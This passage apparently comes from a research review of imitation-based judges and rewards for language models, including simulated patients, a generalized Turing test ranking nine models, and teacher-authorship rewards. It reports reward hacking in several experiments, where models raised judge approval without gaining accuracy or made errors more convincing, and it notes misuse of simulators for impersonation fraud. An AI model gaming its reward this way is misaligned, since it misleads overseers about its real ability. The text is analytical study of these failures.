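| Keeps replies brief and casual | +1.37 |
| Makes small typing errors and uses informal grammar | +0.71 |
| Types in lower case | +0.47 |
| Sometimes gets impatient and ends the chat | +0.26 |
| Uses slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

This list shows how a model might cheat. In a separate set of medical conversations, human patients scored about 3.0 points higher on average than an AI playing a patient. A model could gain 2.8 points just by going from no typing errors to many, but it would lose points for learning to phrase things naturally.

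They explain that the weights reflect whatever separated people from machines in these particular games. Jones and Bergen had told some of the models to use slang, so slang may have become a sign of a machine. The traits also overlap, so the weight of any single trait can be misleading. A different group of models or human players would probably have produced different weights.

Hasan and colleagues used the score to train seven models to play patients talking to a doctor. They collected 12,600 conversations written by various models and paired those in which one scored clearly higher than the other. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the higher-scoring conversation in each pair more probable relative to the lower-scoring one. Unlike GRPO, this method uses a fixed set of examples, so the model has less opportunity to find new ways to raise the score.

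The scores still rose throughout training for most models, and larger models did not improve more than smaller ones. When Hasan and colleagues examined one model trait by trait, they found the biggest change in brevity, the trait with the largest weight. The model's conversations had also become more alike in several respects, including how often it asked follow-up questions and how directly it talked about itself. The researchers treat this as a possible but inconclusive sign of reward hacking. An explicit score makes such changes easy to spot, but someone still has to look for them and decide which are harmful.

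To test whether people noticed the difference, they asked 69 participants to play a doctor and talk to two chatbots side by side. The trained model won 62 per cent of its comparisons, its original version 54 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 34 per cent. Both partners were always chatbots, so these are not win rates against people, and each figure combines results against two opponents. The researchers' Elo ratings, which work as in chess, imply that the trained model would beat its original version about 55 per cent of the time. The training probably made the model seem a little more human, but the experiment can't establish whether it would pass for a real patient.

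The participants gave reasons for their choices that were similar to the traits. Many mentioned brevity, and 18 of 55 mentioned signs of AI such as long dashes. Tests of emotional intelligence showed no consistent decline after training. These tests did not measure whether the simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, which is important if doctors will practise on them.

### Combining a judge with a verifier

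A model can be rewarded for human likeness as well as for getting the task right. A verifiable reward, such as one for passing software tests, covers only what the tests check. *Right in the Right Way* adds a discriminator to catch what the tests miss. The model gets one reward for accuracy and another for work that the discriminator classifies as human. The discriminator keeps training on new examples as the model changes.

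According to the summary, the combination fixed bugs as successfully as training on tests alone, with a significantly lower edit distance (a measure of how much two texts differ). The model also wrote more varied and more human-like stories. In a simple test of reward hacking, the method nearly eliminated the misbehaviour while keeping scores high.

This result probably differs from the earlier examples of models fooling their judges because the two rewards have different weaknesses. A program that exploits a gap in the tests often looks strange, because people rarely write code that way, so the discriminator can penalise it. A program that merely looks human won't pass the tests. To succeed by cheating, the model would have to find code that exploits a gap in the tests and also looks human.

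A programmer can write code that looks normal but handles only the cases the tests cover, and a more capable model might learn to do the same. The method also depends on human examples that are honest and good. If people often take a shortcut, the discriminator will treat it as human. And if the model finds a better solution that no person would write, the reward for resembling human code will penalize it. Developers can limit this last problem by giving correctness more weight, but then the discriminator does less to discourage cheating.

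### When likeness is the goal

The researchers who trained the 2017 chatbots and the bug-fixing model used human likeness as a proxy for better conversation or cleaner code, because they had no direct way to measure everything that this involved. The proxy is most useful when a model is worse than people in most respects, because becoming more humanlike then usually means becoming better. It is less useful once the model can do something that people can't. Researchers who rely on it need to check the quality they care about separately, as Li and colleagues did when they asked people which reply was better.

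Simulated users and patients are more like the computer-game opponents in BotPrize, because resembling a person is close to what their developers want. A good simulator should misspell a question or forget an important detail when a real user would, so it needs the kind of deliberate mistakes that made contest programs useless for other work.

Even so, passing an imitation test one message at a time is not enough. Suppose 60 per cent of users would respond to a chatbot's mistake with a polite question and 40 per cent would get angry. A simulator that always asked politely could pass every individual comparison, since a real user might write each of its questions. But a company that tested its assistant on a thousand of these simulated users would never find out how the assistant handles angry users.

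A fixed judge that compares single messages can't detect this. A discriminator that keeps training on the simulator's messages could in principle, because it would see polite questions more often from the machine than from people. If half its examples came from the machine and half from people, a polite question would have a 62.5 per cent chance of being the machine's, and the simulator would score higher by sometimes writing angry messages. This is an advantage of the older approach, although Gao and colleagues' experiments show how easily such a discriminator can forget what it has learned. Developers who use a fixed judge would need to compare groups of simulated and real users, for example by counting how many in each group complain.

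Simulators become more dangerous if misused as they improve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to write like a specific person is well suited to impersonating that person, and could help criminals commit fraud on a large scale. Hasan and colleagues say they know of no direct way to prevent intentional misuse of their method. Wang and colleagues recommend hidden watermarks in generated text and better programs for detecting it. Watermarks only help if the person running the model leaves them on. A detector is a learned judge, so anyone who can query it repeatedly could use its verdicts as the reward for training the next simulator.

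## Can imitating a stronger model measure or raise ability?

A model may have to hide some of its abilities to pass for a person. It should seldom have to do so to pass for a stronger model, and it may have to get things right that it would otherwise get wrong. In 2026, one group of researchers used this idea to rank language models by how well they imitate one another. Another group trained a small model to write answers that a stronger model would identify as its own.

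### Models that judge imitations of themselves

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as both the target of imitation and the judge. In its Generalized Turing Test, model B exchanges messages with an unknown partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is model A with instructions to imitate B. B chooses when to stop and then outputs 1 for "same model" or 0 for "different model".

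The result is a comparison between the two models. A passes against B, written A ≥<sub>ε</sub> B, if B is right at most 1/2 + ε of the time, where ε is a small margin that the tester chooses. B's advantage over guessing is

*d*(A, B) = (*q* − *f*) / 2

where *q* is the share of its own copies that B accepts and *f* is the share of A's imitations that it accepts. This is the same correction that a two-party test needs when the judge is a person. If B accepts 95 per cent of its copies and 45 per cent of the imitations, it is right 75 per cent of the time and its advantage is 0.25.

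The test needs no fixed list of questions, so developers have no list to train on. The judge also changes with the target, so a model that imitates a strong target must usually convince a strong judge.

A ranking would be easiest to read if the comparison were transitive, meaning that if A passes against B and B passes against C, then A passes against C. This sounds obvious, since A can apparently do whatever B does, and B can imitate C. But A has convinced only B, which may never have asked the questions that C would ask. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that transitivity holds, with some loss of precision, under these main conditions:

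- When B is the judge, it sometimes tells its partner to imitate C and then questions the partner as C would.
- B's questions and verdicts in that role closely match C's own.
- A imitates C at least as well when asked directly as when asked to imitate B imitating C.

The errors add up, and one of them, B's advantage over A, can be multiplied. If B plays the part of C in only one conversation in ten, an advantage of 1 percentage point becomes 10. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that current language models meet these conditions.

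Because the comparison may not be transitive, they also calculate scores that serve the same purpose as chess ratings. A model's fooling score is the average rate at which the other models accept its imitations of them. Its distinguishing score is the share of games it judges correctly, where half of the games are against copies of itself. The Turing score is the average of the two.

### Nine models and 2,160 games

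The researchers ran 2,160 games, covering every pairing of nine models, including each model with itself. The table compares the scores with two outside rankings. The Artificial Analysis index summarises benchmark results, and Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer. Arena did not list Mistral Large.

| Model | Turing score | Fooling score | Distinguishing score | Artificial Analysis rank | Arena rank |
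|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.810 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.747 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.729 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.656 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.571 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 0.471 | 0.495 | 0.448 | 7 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.454 | 0.395 | 0.513 | 8 | 7 |
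| Ministral 8B | 0.445 | 0.380 | 0.510 | 9 | 8 |

The Turing scores rank the nine models in almost the same order as the Artificial Analysis index, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped, even though the test uses no benchmark questions. But the models differ so much in size and ability that almost any measure that separates the largest from the smallest would get most of the order right.

GPT-5.4's results show how a single score can mislead. As a judge, it accepted a copy of itself in only 7 of 39 games. It also rejected nearly every imitator, accepting Gemini in 2 of 38 games and Opus in 1 of 40. Its advantage over Gemini was so small, about 0.06, that Gemini would pass with a margin of 0.1 even though GPT-5.4 rejected it 95 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4's own fooling score is also helped by its being the only model that never had to convince GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 were excluded as a judge,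 Gemini's fooling score would rise from 0.73 to about 0.82, much closer to GPT-5.4's 0.91.

The comparison was often not transitive. At the strictest threshold, where A passes only if B does no better than guessing, A passed against C in just under 60 per cent of the cases where A passed against B and B passed against C. Chance accounts for some of the failures. Most pairings had only 25 games, so the estimate of B's advantage has an error of up to about 7 percentage points, and even a perfect imitator would miss this threshold about half the time. Transitivity necessarily improved with looser thresholds, because at the loosest one every model passes against every other.

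### What the models asked one another

Mitropolsky and colleagues sorted the judges' questions into two kinds: substantive questions, about subjects such as mathematics, logic, science, programming and general facts, and signature questions, about the partner's identity, style or habits. Among the 2,817 games with an exchange to classify, which include a second set of games described below, 62.6 per cent had at least one substantive question and 88.5 per cent had at least one signature question. Only 7.2 per cent had substantive questions alone. The model judges still tested knowledge and reasoning far more often than the people in Jones and Bergen's experiments did.

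To find out how much the signature questions mattered, the researchers repeated some pairings with new instructions. The judge could no longer ask about identity or consider style, and had to ask at least one question that tested ability. Opus had rejected Qwen3 32B's imitation in 24 of 25 games under the original instructions. It rejected only 7 of 25 under the new ones, though Qwen ranks eighth of the nine models on the Artificial Analysis index. When the researchers also told Opus to ask the hardest questions it could check, it rejected the imitation in 15 games.

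The effect varied between pairings. Opus still identified Ministral 8B, the weakest model, in 24 of 25 games. But the result for Qwen suggests that Opus had identified it mostly by its style, and that a few substantive questions were not enough to reveal a large difference in ability. The Turing scores could still correlate with benchmark scores, because stronger models may be better at noticing and copying style as well as at solving problems. In that case, the Turing scores would be evidence of ability only as long as models that copied style better also solved problems better, and training a weak model in the right mannerisms could raise its score without improving its problem solving.

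### The password problem

An able imitator can also fail for lack of information. Suppose every copy of B has a password stored in its configuration, and B asks its partner for the password. A model that matched B in every ability would fail every time because it had never seen the password. Mitropolsky and colleagues use this example to show that failing their test doesn't prove a lack of ability. An intelligent being with an unusual history could fail French's questions about breakfast cereals for much the same reason.

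Their remedy is to let A interview a separate copy of B before the game. A can then ask for the password and imitate B perfectly. The interview has to end before the game starts, because otherwise A could relay the judge's questions to the real B.

In a further 945 games with such an interview, the overall ranking changed little, but some models gained and others lost. Gemini became almost indistinguishable from Opus, while Ministral's fooling score fell from 0.38 to 0.19. In ten transcripts from pairings where the interview had hurt performance, the researchers found that the imitator sometimes reduced what it had learned to a checklist or a caricature. The interview supplies missing facts, but a weak model may not be able to use them.

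### A teacher's verdict as the reward

Mitropolsky and colleagues suggested that their game might also be used to train models. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tests a simpler version in which the judge sees one question and one answer. The student was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher was a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which served as both the target to imitate and the judge.

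The student wrote four answers to each question. For each answer, the teacher received the question and the answer and had to say whether it had written the answer itself, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply before it gives one, and the researchers used the probability of a 1 to calculate the reward:

Reward = log *p*(the teacher claims the answer as its own)

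They trained the student with GRPO, the algorithm Wang and colleagues used to imitate individual users. They never showed the student a correct answer or any of the teacher's answers, and the teacher never had to solve a problem.

When the reward is the logarithm of the probability, raising the probability from 2 to 4 per cent increases the reward as much as raising it from 40 to 80 per cent, so the student can still learn from answers that the teacher is unlikely to claim. In a short pilot on mathematics and programming, this reward raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 points for the plain probability and 7.3 for a yes-or-no reward. Each figure comes from a single run per subject.

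The method should help only if two gaps are positive before training. The capability gap is how much more accurate the teacher is than the student. Without it, the student has nothing to learn from the teacher. The distinguishability gap is how much more often the teacher claims its own answers than it claims the student's. If this gap is missing, the teacher's verdict provides no signal for changing the student. The researchers checked both gaps in four domains: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday matters), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), KodCode (short Python programs), and Spider (database queries).

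| Domain | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Teacher claims its own answers | Teacher claims the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83.7% | 57.9% | 34.7% | 15.7% |
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 55.7% | 43.1% | 31.8% |
| KodCode | 67.1% | 38.8% | 63.0% | 35.1% |
| Spider | 78.2% | 47.9% | 96.3% | 63.8% |

The teacher often failed to recognise its own answers, and on CommonsenseQA it classified nearly two thirds of them as not its own. This is less harmful than it might seem, because GRPO only requires the teacher to favour the better answers among the student's four.

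Positive gaps do not ensure that the student will improve, since it might earn more reward just by copying the teacher's headings or answer length.

### The gains

The researchers trained the student separately in each domain on 1,000 questions, with three runs per domain that differed only in their random choices. They then tested it on questions it had not seen, and a program checked the answers. For comparison, they trained the same student in three other ways. In the first, a verifier gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the second, the same teacher judged whether the answer was correct. In the third, the student was trained to copy 1,000 of the teacher's answers.

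| Domain | Before training | Teacher claims the answer | Gain in points | Verifier | Teacher judges correctness | Copying the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 57.9% | 70.3% | 12.4 | 69.0% | 71.7% | 71.3% |
| GSM8K | 55.7% | 68.8% | 13.0 | 71.9% | 68.9% | 68.6% |
| KodCode | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.4 | 47.0% | 45.7% | 41.6% |
| Spider | 47.9% | 59.8% | 11.9 | 59.0% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

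All twelve runs that used the teacher's claims as the reward showed statistically significant improvement. Runs that used the verifier instead scored about 3 points higher in mathematics and programming, and about 1 point lower in the other two domains. Runs of the same method often differed by several points, so these figures show little more than that the new reward is competitive. The 40.6 per cent for Spider is the average of two runs that scored about 61 per cent and one that scored zero because the checking program rejected the format of its answers.

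The student improved but did not come close to passing. On Spider, its win rate rose from 66 to 78 per cent during training, while the teacher identified 96 per cent of its own answers as its own. On CommonsenseQA, the student's win rate rose only from 17.6 to 22.3 per cent. It also remained 13 to 28 points less accurate than the teacher.

The results also don't show that the student acquired abilities it had entirely lacked. This kind of training can reinforce only answers that the student already produces at least occasionally. Some of the gain may have come from the student producing good answers more consistently, which is useful but different from learning to solve a new kind of problem. The same applies to the verifier-trained student.

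### Why the teacher's claims followed correctness

For three of the domains, the teacher was told that its objective was not to judge which response was better, and was asked to consider its own habits, such as its reasoning strategy and level of detail. Yet it tended to claim the correct answers as its own. Among questions that the student answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, the correct attempts earned a higher average reward in 71 per cent of questions on CommonsenseQA, 83 per cent on GSM8K, 78 per cent on KodCode and 90 per cent on Spider.

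To test whether correct answers merely looked more like the teacher's, the researchers took 100 correct answers from each domain and made each one wrong with as small a change as possible, such as replacing the final number 796 with 797. They also added a line reading "Candidate response" at the top of both versions. Making a typical answer wrong cut the teacher's probability of claiming it by a factor of about 3.5 on CommonsenseQA, 12 on GSM8K, 17 on KodCode and 72 on Spider. The added line raised or lowered the probability by a factor of only about 2.

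This is good evidence that the teacher's claims depended on more than one superficial feature, but it is a fairly easy test. An answer that derives 796 and then reports 797 contradicts itself, and the teacher may have been rejecting the contradiction. About a third of the Spider changes were cruder than intended, for example because they made the query return nothing. A single added line also can't represent every aspect of style, such as length, wording and layout. When the researchers adjusted for 22 surface features of the answers, correctness and reward were still related, but only weakly on CommonsenseQA.

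The teacher may in effect have been judging the quality of the answers. When the researchers asked it separately whether each answer was correct, its replies agreed fairly well with its claims of authorship, and very closely on Spider. The instructions for Spider may have encouraged this by asking whether the teacher "would plausibly have produced" the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues, which found no consistent ability in models to recognise their own answers because the models picked whichever answer seemed best.

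If so, asking about authorship may be an indirect way of asking about correctness, with no clear benefit. Asking about correctness directly did about as well in training, apart from the failed Spider run. It was also better at identifying correct answers on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, and about as good in the other two domains.

### Credit for partly correct answers

On hard questions, the teacher's claims had an advantage over the verifier as a source of reward. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of four answers that all get the same reward. The verifier, which scores each answer one or zero, gave all four the same reward in 74 to 93 per cent of groups, depending on the domain. With the teacher's claims as the reward, this happened in at most about 1 per cent of groups.

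A difference in reward is useful only if it favours the better answer. The researchers could check this on KodCode, where each problem comes with several tests and a program can pass some and fail others. In 259 groups, all four programs were wrong but did not all pass the same share of the tests. When two programs from the same group passed different numbers of tests, the one that passed more earned the higher reward in 61.8 per cent of cases. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the teacher's verdict contains some information about partial success but is often wrong.

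That helps explain how an imperfect teacher could match a perfect verifier in training. The verifier was always right but usually gave no preference, while the teacher gave one nearly every time and was right more often than not. In programming, a verifier that rewarded the share of tests passed might recover much of this advantage, but multiple-choice questions have no equivalent partial score.

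### When the win rate rose and accuracy fell

Companies often don't reveal the probabilities behind their models' replies, so the researchers ran a second version with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, asking it about each answer ten times. If it claimed the answer *m* times, the reward was log((*m* + 1)/12). They ran this version only once in each domain.

| Domain | Win rate at the start | Win rate at the end | Change in accuracy, in points |
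|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 69.9% | 78.8% | +13.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.9% | 88.0% | −22.7 |
| KodCode | 67.2% | 76.9% | +6.9 |
| Spider | 68.7% | 77.0% | +15.6 |

On GSM8K, the student became slightly better at passing for the teacher while its measured accuracy fell from 55.7 to 33.1 per cent. It had begun writing its final answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, which the checking program did not accept. The notation gave GPT-5 Mini no reason to mark the student down, so the reward did not discourage it.

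The fall may not mean the student got worse at arithmetic, because a correct number in the wrong notation also counts as an error. Scoring the answers again with a program that accepts both notations would show how much of the fall came from arithmetic mistakes. In the terms used for verifiers, the checking program lacked completeness, meaning it could reject correct answers. The change in notation still matters if other software has to read the answers, because a model is less useful when that software can't read its output, however good its reasoning.

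GPT-5 Mini was also a lenient judge on this task. At the start, it claimed about 85 per cent of the student's answers, although the student could solve only about 56 per cent of such problems. It must therefore have claimed many wrong answers, and the win rate started so high that it had little room to rise.

The score of zero on Spider had a similar cause, although there the teacher was judging correctness. The student began adding explanations around its database queries, and in 1,030 of 1,034 test answers it used a format that the checking program rejected. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* recommends adding a simple format check to the reward. That should prevent this fault, which was easy to find because accuracy collapsed.

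The successful Spider runs had a less visible problem. The student got more answers right, but its remaining errors became more convincing to the teacher. Between the student's first and second attempts at the training questions, the teacher's average probability of claiming a wrong answer rose from under 40 per cent to nearly 50 per cent.

### Judges that accept convincing errors

In another experiment, a model's errors became more convincing but its accuracy did not improve. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, on its own judgments. The model wrote several answers to each GSM8K problem and judged whether each was correct without seeing the right answer. Training then reinforced the answers it had accepted. Zhou used a separate program to check the final numbers and kept its results out of both the judging and the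 training.

The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent, which is an example of reward hacking.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off. If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, *w* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *r* the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

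Acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*w* − *ar*

The overstatement of a model's success can never exceed 1 − *a*, where *a* is the proportion of answers it gets right. It can therefore reach 80 points for a model that is right 20 per cent of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. The risk is greatest on tasks where the model is often wrong, which are also the tasks its developers most want it to improve on.

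Adding judges did not solve the problem. Models from other companies also accepted the same wrong answers, and when Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. Using all three as the reward made the problem worse, because the model learned to produce answers that all of them accepted.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own solution before considering the model's answer. It accepted about 1 per cent of them, compared with 72 per cent when it was told to recalculate but not to write down its solution first. This only works if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, a smaller judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did worse when it had to write one first.

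Zhou's result doesn't contradict the gains on GSM8K with DeepSeek as the teacher. DeepSeek was far stronger than its student, whereas Zhou's model mostly judged itself. Zhou's model also had less to gain from any reward in that setting. Even rewarding it for correct answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a judge's approval can rise when accuracy doesn't than that the judge prevented a large improvement.

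DeepSeek also judged each answer without first solving the problem, so its verdict was vulnerable in the same way. Having it solve each problem first might have made the reward harder to exploit, but part of the method's appeal was that the teacher didn't have to do this.

### Can models recognise their own writing?

A teacher can be a poor judge of authorship in other ways. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a given text, and their accuracy was close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. When asked only whether they had written the text themselves, most scored below the 90 per cent that a model could have reached by always saying no. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that the evidence is mixed, since Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognise their own text and could become very good at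 it with further training.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* also tested showing the teacher two answers side by side, as the three-party form does for human judges. It paired each of the student's answers with one of DeepSeek's. On CommonsenseQA, DeepSeek gave an average probability of 73 per cent that the student's answer was its own when that answer came first, and under 10 per cent when the same answer came second. The other domains showed similar effects. This version was not used for training because the order of the answers mattered so much more than their content.

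Panickssery and colleagues also found that models better at recognising their own text tended to favour it more when judging quality. A teacher might therefore overrate a student that has learned to sound like it, both during training and in any later evaluation that uses the teacher as a judge.

Researchers still disagree about how strong this self-preference is. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models check answers against requirements that a program could verify. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. But 97 per cent of GPT-5's verdicts were right overall, so the ratio compares rare errors. On an instruction-following test, the bias was clear in only two of twelve models. Combining verdicts from several models reduced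 the bias but did not remove it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier methods counted confusion as favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, and may pick a wrong one whoever wrote it. They therefore compared how often a model preferred its own wrong answer with how often it preferred another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, such confusion accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

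Their comparison is a better test of favouritism because it measures whether authorship makes a difference when the answers are equally wrong. It suggests that the bias is real in some models but usually much smaller than people had thought. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds no significant self-preference after allowing for the quality of the work and the severity of the judge, but a clear effect when the work is labelled as the judge's own or another's. Removing such labels may therefore avoid some of the bias. Confusion is still a problem for training, since a student can as easily exploit a judge that can't identify the right answer as one that favours its own style.

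### What established the gains

The win rates alone would not have shown which students had become more capable. With DeepSeek as the teacher, the win rate on CommonsenseQA rose by less than 5 points while accuracy rose by 12.4. With GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, the win rate on GSM8K rose by about 3 points while accuracy fell by 22.7. The scores from Zhou's judge indicated a large improvement where there was none. In each case, measuring the real effect required a separate program that had no part in the reward.

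These programs checked multiple-choice answers, numbers, short programs and database queries, and each student was trained and tested in a single domain. These tests are too narrow to show that the student became more intelligent. The experiments used one small student model and two teachers, and only DeepSeek's results come from repeated runs. They don't show whether a large model would gain from imitating a slightly better one, where both gaps would be small.

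The method is also less useful because it needs a verifier. When one exists, developers can train on it directly, although the teacher's partial credit might still help when nearly every answer fails. When a strong teacher will write answers, copying 1,000 of them worked about as well as asking for 8,000 verdicts, except perhaps in programming. The teacher's claims would be most valuable for work that no program can check, such as giving advice or writing an essay. But a student could earn the same reward for advice that was only more convincing as for advice that was better, and developers would need experts in the subject to tell the difference.
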